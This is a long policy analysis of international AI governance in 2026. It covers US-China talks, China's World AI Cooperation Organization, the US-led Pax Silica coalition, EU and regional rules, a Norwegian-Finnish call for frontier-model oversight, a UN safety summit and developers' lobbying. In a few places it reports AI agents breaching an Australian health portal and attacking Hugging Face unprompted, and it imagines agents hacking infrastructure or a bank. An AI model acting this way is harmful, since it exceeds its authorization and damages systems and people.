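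There is also a good practical case for a direct line between the US and China. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents gaining access to sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. The government whose agents did it would need to quickly convince the other that it had not ordered an attack. A vote among 193 countries would not help, and the two governments could not simply take military AI to the UN's new dialogue because its mandate excludes the subject.

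That argument is much weaker for civilian accidents. VOA reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal, and Australia is not part of the US–China channel. A wider system is also feasible. Within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others, directly or through the IAEA, of a nuclear accident that could affect them. A similar convention for AI could get warnings to Australia as well as China. A direct line therefore seems necessary for military crises, but keeping all incident reports between two countries seems to be more of a choice.

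This probably does not amount to regime shifting yet, because the two governments have agreed to exchange warnings and testing practices, not to write rules. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends limiting the cooperation to a modest technical exchange that leaves out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. The term would fit better if Washington and Beijing agreed on testing standards and then told other governments that no wider body needed to write any.

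How the two governments use the results of their talks should help to distinguish the explanations. Avoidance becomes less likely if they agree on a definition of an incident and offer it to the UN dialogue in New York in May 2027, or if they extend warnings to other affected countries. It becomes more likely if they keep the definition secret and cite their talks as a reason to oppose similar work elsewhere. Internal records from before May 2026 would be stronger evidence, particularly if they showed that officials had considered a wider forum and why they rejected it.

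Private talks between rivals can also lead to a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union worked out much of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves, then presented identical drafts to an eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva in August 1967. The other governments demanded changes, including a stronger commitment to disarmament, and the treaty opened for signature the following July.

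## The World AI Cooperation Organization as an alternative body

China supports the UN's work on AI and negotiates directly with the United States, but it has also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the most ambitious attempt so far to create a new international body for AI. The theories of institutional choice do not settle whether China wants WAICO to challenge existing institutions or to do work that they neglect. When Guey and colleagues studied WAICO in June 2026, it had few rules from which to judge its purpose, but it now has a treaty and members.

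### From a speech to a treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, together with a thirteen-point plan for global AI governance. The proposal built on Xi Jinping's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, a declaration without staff or members. No country had formally announced that it would join WAICO before the signing ceremony in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement that day.

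Reuters counts 10 African and 12 Asian countries among the 29. *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, published by the car website Supercar Blondie, gives a full list that matches those regional counts. The list includes Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa, but no member of the G7 or the OECD. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, which belong to the BRICS group with China, are also missing.

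On 31 July, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). On 9 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the organization had 38 founding members, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). That is about a fifth of the UN's membership. The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, has more than 130 members, so most developing countries have not signed.

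The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress ratified the agreement on 6 November, and Guo said China was the first country to do so. Russia's government accepted it on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti (2026).

### What the members agreed to

WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organization with its seat in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its members commit to upholding the purposes of the UN Charter and to promoting cooperation and governance that keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The Russian news agency Sputnik (2026) reports that WAICO also aims to widen access to AI technology and services.

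Kazakhstan published a draft of the agreement before signing it. According to the Kazakh news site Zakon.kz, members would develop common approaches to the governance, standardization and safe development of AI under the draft, for civilian purposes only. The public could comment until 15 July, the day before the signing ceremony, which left the government little time to act on any comments.

Russia's foreign ministry has since published the agreement, according to the Russian business site Klerk.ru. Klerk.ru describes four kinds of work:

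- exchanging experience and technology
- aligning national AI strategies
- running joint research and education projects
- bringing AI into industry, medicine and other fields

The Chinese government is the depositary, which means that it receives the other states' notices of acceptance.

The Xinhua and Klerk.ru summaries of the agreement leave out the voting system, the budget, the terms for withdrawal and the number of ratifications needed for it to take effect, so they don't show who controls the organization.

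It is also uncertain whether WAICO legally exists yet. Klerk.ru gives 26 November 2026 as the effective date of both the agreement and the Russian decree that accepted it. The date probably applies only to the decree, since many Russian government decrees take effect seven days after publication and this one was published on 18 November. On 9 November, Guo was still talking about preparations and putting the organization into operation.

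### Scoring a proposal

Guey and colleagues tried to locate WAICO among existing arrangements before it had a record to judge. They chose fifteen AI governance instruments and institutions, ranging from the EU's AI Act to a statement by BRICS leaders, and scored each from public documents. To summarize what each one stands for, Guey and colleagues use this formula:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

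Each term is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how much the founding document emphasizes the principle. A negative result means rights and safety carry more weight. A second score, breadth, runs from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body any state may join. A third, from 0 to 2, measures the emphasis on closing the gap between rich and poor countries. The last score, formalization, counts how many of five features a body has: a published charter, permanent staff, a budget, a voting procedure and a settled list of members.

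| Case | Orientation | Breadth | Development | Formalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| China's 2023 initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | −1.0 | 0.50 | 1 | 4 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
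| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 0 | 5 |

WAICO's formalization score is out of date. It should now score at least two out of five for the agreement and the list of signatories, and probably more, because founding treaties normally set voting rules and provide for a secretariat.

The breadth score measures which countries may join, not how many have. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), founded in 2020 around human rights and democratic values, scores half as much as WAICO. Yet it had 44 member countries after it merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024, six more than WAICO has now.

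### Is the niche really empty?

The study's claim that WAICO fills a gap is based on a map of the fifteen cases, in which only WAICO and China's own 2023 initiative combine universal membership with a sovereignty-and-development orientation.

The table gives a reason to doubt that the corner is empty. UNESCO's recommendation has the same breadth and development scores as WAICO, and its orientation score is also positive. The corner is empty only if its boundary on orientation is set above +1.0, and the study does not justify setting it there.

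Three principles add to the index and two, rights and safety, subtract from it, so scores run from −2 to +3. A body that fully emphasized all five would score +1, so zero is not a natural boundary either. UNESCO's score is consistent with a strong emphasis on all five principles, but WAICO's +2.0 is not. The three positive terms cannot exceed 3, so rights and safety together must have received at most 1 point out of 2. WAICO therefore looks distinctive partly because it puts less emphasis on rights and safety.

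The choice of cases also matters. An earlier inventory listed more than a hundred bodies, and Guey and colleagues selected prominent examples from four blocs, one of them led by China. They left out the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that almost every state has joined and that works to close the digital divide. In their view, the ITU would sit near the centre of the map and is in any case a technical agency rather than a general rule-maker for AI.

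But they did not score the ITU, and the preamble to its constitution recognizes each state's sovereign right to regulate its telecommunications and the importance of economic and social development. Those are two of the three principles that move a body towards WAICO's corner. The second argument is stronger, but it assumes that WAICO will make general rules, and most of the work that Klerk.ru describes is also technical cooperation.

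Guey and colleagues acknowledge that they compared a founding statement, which tends to be broad, with negotiated legal texts, and that they did not test whether other coders would assign the same scores. Four of the five work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. A narrower version of their claim still holds, namely that WAICO would be the first permanent organization devoted to AI in general that any state can join and that makes development its main purpose.

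### Three predictions

The study's first prediction was that WAICO's members would mostly be developing countries from outside the Western-led bodies, and the list of signatories so far fits it well.

The second was that WAICO would impose no political condition on membership. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that China had founded it with "like-minded" countries, according to 吳 in *中國成立世界人工智能合作組織29國參與 促進AI國際合作全球治理*. But it seems unlikely that Brazil, Cuba and Myanmar would all meet the same political condition.

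The third prediction was that few countries would belong to both WAICO and GPAI. Three of WAICO's first 29 signatories, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, are also GPAI members. A random group of 29 countries would include six or seven of GPAI's 44 members on average, so the overlap is small, as predicted.

But the reason may not be the one the study gives. Six GPAI members were outside the OECD at the merger, and three of them (Brazil, Senegal and Serbia) signed the WAICO agreement. None of the OECD's 38 members did. GPAI's commitment to democratic values did not keep these three from joining it, or from joining WAICO, which has no such commitment. Wealth, or closeness to the United States, may distinguish the two groups better than values do.

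### The energy agency

Two earlier cases show what can happen after states create an alternative to an established institution. The first is the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), which Germany, Spain and Denmark promoted as a counterweight to the International Energy Agency (IEA).

IRENA did not replace the IEA. The IEA's most important function is its emergency oil system, which requires members that import oil to hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. IRENA collects data, advises governments and helps them plan, but has no comparable power. It admits countries that could not join the IEA because they were outside the OECD.

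The two agencies soon began to cooperate, signing a partnership agreement in 2012 and writing a joint report on the energy transition for Germany's G20 presidency in 2017. The IEA also gave renewables more attention, with a regular market report from 2012. The new competitor may have prompted this, but solar panels were becoming much cheaper in those years, and an energy agency would have had to cover them anyway.

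### The infrastructure bank

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) is the closer parallel because China proposed it in October 2013 and hosts it. China had long complained that its voting shares at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) were too small for the size of its economy. The United States urged its allies to stay out of the new bank. Britain announced in March 2015 that it would join anyway, and Germany, France and Italy followed within days. The bank opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members.

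The AIIB also ended up complementing the older institution. Three of its first four loans, in June 2016, were for projects it financed jointly with established development banks, including the World Bank. Joint lending let the AIIB use their staff and procedures while it built its own. It still lends much less than the World Bank.

It is harder to say whether the AIIB led the older institutions to reform. In December 2015, a week before the AIIB's treaty took effect, the US Congress approved a package that raised China's voting share at the IMF. Governments had agreed on the package in 2010, three years before Xi proposed the AIIB, so the AIIB could not have caused that agreement. It may have helped end the delay in Congress. In 2018 the World Bank's members also agreed to raise China's share, as part of a capital increase that the World Bank needed for other reasons.

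China kept considerable control over the AIIB. Votes depend mainly on capital, and China holds about 26 per cent of them. Major decisions, such as changes to the bank's charter, need 75 per cent of the vote, so China alone can block them. IRENA, by contrast, gives each member one vote. A similar rule in WAICO would give China one vote in 38, while weighting votes by contributions could give it a veto.

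| | IRENA | AIIB | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older institution | IEA | World Bank | Several, none dominant |
| Founding members | 75 signatories at the founding conference | 57 | 38 |
| Rich democracies among the founders | Germany, Spain, Denmark | Britain, Germany, France | None among the first 29 |
| What it offers members | Data and advice | Loans, from capital of $100 billion | Training, technology and joint projects |
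| Effect on the older institution | Complemented it, perhaps encouraged reform | Complemented it, perhaps encouraged reform | Too early to tell |

In both precedents, the founders also belonged to the older institution and wanted to keep using it, which gave them a reason to prefer cooperation. Most of WAICO's members belong to neither the OECD nor the network of AI safety institutes, so they would lose little if WAICO competed with either. They would lose more if it competed with the UN, where all of them are members and developing countries have more votes than any other group.

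### Rival or helper?

The argument that WAICO is a rival starts with its founders' statements about existing arrangements. A commentary in the state-run Economic Daily (2026) says AI governance is badly fragmented and seriously under-represents developing countries. Xi described WAICO as an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said the organization could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI.

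If the members also adopt common standards, as the Kazakh draft envisages, these could compete with those of the OECD or the technical standards bodies. Creating a new organization to reduce fragmentation is also questionable, since it adds another body to the existing ones.

Beijing presents WAICO as a supporter of the UN. Klerk.ru reports that the organization will use the UN as its central platform. Guo said it would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, which would leave negotiating global rules to others.

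UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave the project some backing. He attended the signing and the next day called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, adding that every nation needs a seat at the table. But "natural development" describes WAICO's origin, and Xinhua's account of the speech contains nothing that gives WAICO a role in the UN system. WAICO is an independent organization, so it does not answer to the General Assembly for its budget or rules.

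Guey and colleagues consider whether WAICO competes with the Western groups, complements the UN or coordinates the Global South, and they find that the last reading fits best. On that reading, WAICO is more a caucus with a headquarters than a rival set of rules. This conclusion is more moderate than their use of Morse and Keohane's term "competitive regime creation" suggests.

The Group of 77 already gives developing countries a caucus at the UN, so WAICO would have to offer them something more, most likely permanent staff and access to Chinese technology. WAICO also has members outside the Group of 77, including Russia, Belarus and Serbia.

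The evidence favours the moderate reading for now. Governments' announced aims neither contradict nor significantly modify existing rules, so WAICO does not yet meet Morse and Keohane's test for a challenge. WAICO is limited to civilian uses, as are the UN's panel and dialogue. Its members also do not behave as if they had chosen a side. Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the WAICO agreement three weeks after he signed his country's accession to the US-led Pax Silica (Government of Kazakhstan, *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure*, 2026).

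This could change once WAICO starts issuing documents. If its members agree on a definition of an AI incident and take it to the UN dialogue in May 2027, they will be acting as a caucus. If they adopt their own testing standard and tell companies to ignore all others, WAICO will meet Morse and Keohane's test.

### Power over frontier safety

Safety is one of WAICO's aims, but no government has announced that the organization will have the power to inspect data centres, test models before release or stop a training run. Its powers extend only to sharing science and setting standards, the two weakest that a safety body might hold.

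Even if the World AI Cooperation Organization had stronger powers, its membership would limit their effect. China is the only signatory with developers near the frontier, and it can regulate them without an international organization. The organization would have no authority over American developers because the United States has not joined.

China's interest in openness could also complicate any later attempt at control. The opening speaker at the July conference asked how people could guarantee safety once algorithms take part in decisions, but the first of the speech's four recommendations concerned innovation and included support for open-source development (人民日报, 2026). Openly released models are attractive to countries that cannot afford to train their own. But once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, and an inspectorate cannot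 recall the weights.

WAICO could still affect safety through its members' markets. By a rough count, the countries known to have signed have more than a third of the world's people, though over 40 per cent of those people live in China. Their governments could agree to buy only models that had passed common tests, and WAICO could train the testers. American companies would then have a commercial reason to submit their models. A Chinese model that failed would be a harder case, because the testers would work for an organization that China proposed, hosts and perhaps largely funds.

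## US-led, regional and middle-power coalitions

WAICO will accept any state as a member. Other governments have preferred smaller groups: a US-led supply-chain coalition, regional organizations with their own AI rules, and a loose set of middle powers that wants international oversight of frontier models.

### Fewer members, faster agreement

The founders of a small coalition have fewer governments to persuade and can leave out those most likely to object. They can also settle the text before inviting others, who must then accept it as it stands. By contrast, 88 countries, including the United States, supported the declaration from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, according to ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026), but a text acceptable to that many governments can demand very little of any of them.

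The drawback of a small group is that its rules cover less of the world's frontier computing. In an invented example, testing rules are rated for strictness from 0 to 10, and no group can adopt a stricter rule than its least willing member will accept. Country A has 75 per cent of frontier computing and will accept nothing above 1. A second large country has 15 per cent and will accept up to 4. Four middle powers share the remaining 10 per cent and will accept up to 8.

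| Group | Strictest rule it can adopt | Frontier computing covered |
|---|---|---|
| All six countries | 1 | 100 per cent |
| Everyone except Country A | 4 | 25 per cent |
| The four middle powers | 8 | 10 per cent |

If rules weaker than 3 fail to catch dangerous models, the agreement among all six is useless, and the group without Country A does better even with a quarter of the coverage. But if the most dangerous models come from Country A, both smaller groups leave out the developers who make them. Their best hope is that those developers want to sell in their markets.

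Which countries join a coalition can matter more than how many join. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which writes guidelines for nuclear exports, began in 1975 with seven countries. Its guidelines are not legally binding, but the seven included both the United States and the Soviet Union, so the main rivals followed the same guidelines. A similar group for frontier AI would need to include both the United States and China.

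### Pax Silica

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined early the next year. The largest expansion came at a second summit on 25 and 26 June 2026, when ten more signatories joined, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). They included Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina, Kazakhstan and the EU. The European Commission signed for the EU (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

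*Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, counts 25 signatories to the declaration by August. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. The counts agree if Taiwan takes part without having signed.

At the June summit, 35 governments signed a statement on AI opportunity. Not all of them belong to Pax Silica, but some reports confuse the statement with the Pax Silica declaration and give the group 35 members. MLex summarizes the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The National reports that Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

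Neither text creates an enforceable duty. In the founding declaration of Pax Silica, the members "encourage", "seek" and "intend", but set no deadlines, inspections or penalties. They call trustworthy AI systems essential to security and list frontier models among the technologies they want to cooperate on. They promise nothing about testing those models, reporting incidents or limiting training.

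Even the main benefit of membership, access to advanced technology, is uncertain. Members say only that they "will endeavor to provide access" for trusted partners. In June 2026, the same month as the summit, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off every foreign national from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with no exception for partners, according to The National. Helberg defended a careful approach to releasing advanced models, saying that friendly countries could otherwise come under attack. The US government does restrict dangerous models when it sees a need, but it makes those decisions unilaterally.

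### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten participants in Pax Silica went a little further. The United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today reprints. They agreed on what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, called the protection of both "a shared endeavor", and resolved to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five:

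- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in key industries
- cooperation across the supply chain
- safe harbours and hubs for supply-chain security
- security and resilience

The last is the most likely place for work on model safety. The ten governments' definition of sensitive technology includes technology whose "unauthorized transfer or misuse" could threaten their security, which would cover a stolen model or one that criminals use for hacking. The definition fits accidents less well, since nobody had stolen the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July or told them to attack.

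The definitions could still help a future safety body, because ten governments now use the same terms for what they want to protect. The United Arab Emirates has also proposed a system to verify where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). An inspectorate looking for undeclared training runs would want much the same information.

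The day after the signing, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that the technology should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed groups and divisions along ideological lines, VOA reports. At the launch of Pax Silica in December 2025, the State Department had already said that the initiative was not meant to isolate any one country. That statement is hard to reconcile with a draft State Department letter that Reuters saw in August 2026. The draft warns partners that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", according to The Straits Times' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race with China*. It does not name China, although the American official who spoke to Reuters did.

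Bean supports Pax Silica but reports complaints that it is unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in its membership, which leaves out Canada and Mexico. He describes a hub-and-spoke design, in which Washington combines a common declaration with a separate agreement for each partner. This lets Washington finish one deal without waiting for the others, but it gives the partners little collective influence over American policy. If Japan and Germany both wanted tests for frontier models, for example, the declaration would not give them a vote on the matter.

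### Regional rules

The regional texts on AI vary greatly in strength, and the strongest is harder to join than the Council of Europe convention.

| Text | Legal force | What it asks of a frontier developer | Who can join |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law, with fines | Tests, risk reduction and incident reports for the largest models sold in the EU | EU members, plus a few close neighbours that adopt EU law |
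| Council of Europe convention | Binding on states that ratify it, once it is in force | Nothing directly, because each state chooses how to regulate companies | Council members, states that helped negotiate it, and others by invitation |
| African Union strategy | None | Nothing | African Union members |
| ASEAN guide | None | Voluntary good practice | ASEAN members, though any company may follow it |

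The EU's AI Act comes closest to doing a safety body's work. A developer that sells in Europe a model above the Act's computing threshold must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, wherever the developer is based. The European Commission can demand information, test the model itself, order the developer to withdraw it and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

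The Act has two large gaps as a substitute for a global body. First, it does not require a licence before training and applies mainly to what developers put on the European market, so a dangerous model that stays inside an American laboratory is largely outside it. It also exempts AI built only for military or national security purposes. Second, countries outside the EU have no vote on its rules. Havtil's *EU AI collaboration under the spotlight in Norway* notes that the Act is set to become law in Norway, which is not an EU member. A government in Africa or Asia would probably find it much harder than Norway does to accept rules that others adopted.

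The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Israel, Canada and Japan, none of them members, have signed. The convention requires states to assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to consider banning some uses. But it does not cover national defence, lets states exempt national security, and has no inspectors. It takes effect only after five ratifications, including three by member states.

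For governments building a safety body from an existing regional one, the convention would provide a better legal framework and the EU a better enforcement office. States could in principle add a protocol on frontier models to the convention and ask the Commission's AI Office to share its methods. However, the convention's commitment to democracy and human rights would make it a poor fit for China, which hosts some of the most important developers.

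The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) adopted its AI guide in February 2024, and the African Union adopted its continental AI strategy that July. The guide advises companies on responsible use, and the strategy deals mostly with development, skills and infrastructure, so neither could restrain a frontier developer. The two organizations' member states could still share testers or agree on conditions for buying AI systems, which would give them more influence than any one of them has alone.

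Small regional groups can also take up frontier AI safety without new law. Norway will make it the main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). The region's ministers have adopted a joint statement on digital sovereignty because they worry about depending on a few suppliers for critical services.

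### A coalition without Washington or Beijing

Norway has also looked beyond its region, agreeing with Canada in March 2026 to explore frontier models with safety as "a foundational design principle" (Norwegian government, *Canada-Norway joint statement on AI*, 2026). The two countries also wanted more AI capacity of their own and less dependence on foreign technology. The agreement did not include a model or a budget.

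A larger initiative followed on 21 September. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the statement that appears on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Leaders or ministers from 20 countries signed, along with the president of the European Commission. They made three requests:

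1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory tests before release and enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organizations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.
3. UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

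Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The statement does not establish the institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it also does not bind its signatories or specify any threshold. The United States, China, Britain and France were all absent from the first list of signatories.

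At least eight of the 20 countries that asked the UN to consider a regulator, including Australia, Germany, Singapore and Norway itself, had already joined Pax Silica, a coalition whose leader opposes global regulation. Bahrain's positions are even harder to reconcile. In June it signed the statement that favours growth over strict regulation, but in September it endorsed mandatory testing.

Such signatures may mean little because they impose so few obligations. Some governments may also have changed their minds after the summer's incidents, which the September statement mentions. Or they may never have seen a conflict, since a country can want both American chips and safe American models. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wrote that he wanted to harness AI for his country and that safeguards would need international cooperation because the risks cross borders, according to The Straits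 Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the call, according to the UN technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, in HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The group still has little control over frontier training, because most large developers are in the United States and China, which stayed away, but its members do have customers for those developers' products. President Emmanuel Macron of France has promoted a separate Paris Call for AI Security, signed by 18 leaders of states and governments and 11 AI industry leaders. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Middle powers could use that condition to put pressure on American and Chinese companies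 without either government's consent, instead of depending on developers' goodwill.

### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. António Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to provide independent, credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists what he wants in the framework: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for every country to implement them.

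Gill said beforehand that the framework would help countries build their own AI safety systems and would not be a treaty or a regulation. Guterres told the summit that he did not assume one model would suit every country, but wanted national approaches to use comparable assessments and common terms, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). The framework is less ambitious than the institution proposed in the Norwegian and Finnish call, but it is easier to negotiate because a government that rejects foreign inspectors could still agree on what counts as an incident.

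Many countries have little to coordinate. According to figures Gill cited from the *World Development Report 2026*, rich countries have 500 computer security incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Models also have to be tested in more languages. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN's scientific panel, said that models perform markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, so a model that passes its safety tests in English may be less safe for people in Barbados.

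Guterres has proposed a fund for building AI capacity, with an initial target of about $3 billion. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that the summit's closing text names no donors, and it found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The organizers had not planned to negotiate an agreement, so the lack of one is hardly a failure, but it means that the hosts' calls for others to act represent only the hosts.

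The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, made a more concrete demand. Asked whether an AI developer should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and whether her government should have a switch to cut off access to a model in an emergency, she answered yes to both. She wanted the switch to be a condition of purchase. A developer could refuse such a condition from one small island and lose almost nothing. It would find refusal more expensive if Caribbean or African governments bought together, and if European governments asked for the same thing. (A switch that blocks access in Barbados would not stop an agent running on servers abroad from attacking a Barbadian bank, so the two demands deal with different dangers.)

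Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, before the deadline. The deadline falls in November 2027, a year after the summit and two months after the start of the General Assembly session that may review the UN's panel and dialogue. Governments could include the framework in that review. If they start a separate process instead, small delegations will have to follow both.

### Kazakhstan in two coalitions

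Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan joins U.S.-led Pax Silica initiative* confirms that it joined Pax Silica and also signed the statement on AI opportunity, and Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China* places it among WAICO's founders. Press reports from August call it the only country in both groups, but that may no longer be true, because WAICO has since grown from 34 signatories to 38.

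The Kazakh government says it wants Pax Silica to bring investment, technology transfer and better links with advanced economies. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) attributes the country's membership in both Pax Silica and WAICO to its long-standing "multi-vector" foreign policy, under which it seeks practical relations with competing powers without aligning exclusively with any of them. Kazakhstan also gave up little by joining both, since the two groups have not imposed conflicting duties so far.

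A comparison of memberships shows how poorly the idea of two blocs fits once the Norwegian and Finnish call is included.

| Country | Pax Silica | Call for control, first signatories | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | No | No |
| China | No | No | Yes |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | No |
| South Africa | No | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | No | Yes | No |

About 130 of the UN's 193 members belong to neither of the first two camps, based on Bean's 24 countries and WAICO's 38 and counting Kazakhstan, which is on both lists, once. If every EU state counts as a participant because the EU signed, about 110 members still belong to neither.

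The two groups nevertheless overlap less than chance would produce, with only one shared member out of 61. That member, Kazakhstan, is also unusual because it mined about 40 per cent of the world's uranium in 2025, which gives the US government a reason to tolerate behaviour it might punish in a less useful partner. Kazakhstan's case therefore shows that a country can belong to both groups, but not that most countries could do so on equally good terms.

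Washington's draft letter is the most direct threat to that position. The copy Reuters saw was undated, and the State Department has not publicly adopted it. If the department sends and enforces it, Kazakhstan will have to choose, and the 34 other governments that signed the June statement will have a reason to stay out of WAICO. Kazakhstan's absence from the San Francisco signatories does not prove that this pressure has begun, because Germany and the EU did not sign that day either.

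The division between the blocs could also deepen without an ultimatum. WAICO's members want to exchange technology, while the San Francisco signatories want to keep sensitive technology from hostile actors. A joint laboratory in Kazakhstan with Chinese engineers and American chips would bring these aims into conflict. Kazakhstan could still propose the same draft definition of an AI incident to both groups, because sharing a definition would not create that conflict.

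## How AI developers respond

States decide whether to join a safety body, but a few companies build the models it would inspect and employ many of the people who know how to test them. A developer that dislikes a rule can respond in six main ways, which run roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Move | What makes it believable | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Lobby the home state | Jobs, tax revenue and the national lead in AI | Voters, and rivals who lobby the other way |
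| Shape technical standards | Staff who understand the tests | Governments that hire their own experts |
| Sign part of a code | The code is voluntary | The law behind the code still applies |
| Offer a voluntary substitute | The company can start at once | Nobody can enforce it |
| Withhold a product | A company can block users by country | Customers turn to a competitor |
| Relocate | Companies can register and rent computing abroad | Staff, data centres, export law, and rules that apply wherever the product is sold |

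The evidence on these moves comes from developers' responses to European, American and Californian rules.

### Lobbying the home state

OpenAI published much of its campaign over state laws. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration for relief from state AI rules, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Asks Trump for Relief From State AI Regulations*. In July the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on such rules, which left the states free to regulate AI.

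OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Gavin Newsom, the governor of California. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked the state to treat a frontier developer as compliant with its requirements if the developer signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI tests models for the Commerce Department.

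The EU code is the much stronger option. It helps a company show that it complies with a law enforced by fines, whereas an agreement with CAISI is voluntary. The blogger nomadsvagabonds objects in *The Safe Harbor Trap* that such agreements often cover only specific tests. Under OpenAI's wording, one such agreement would have been enough to meet California's requirements.

SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, concedes much less. State officials may accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of California's, but only if those rules are about as strict or stricter. Signing the EU code does not count as compliance.

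By July 2026 OpenAI was promoting what it calls reverse federalism, in which states pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, praised California, New York and Illinois for converging on published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. He wanted states to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. Nair (2026), in *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills*, reports that OpenAI endorsed four California bills in September, including one on independent risk assessments and one on standards for AI auditors.

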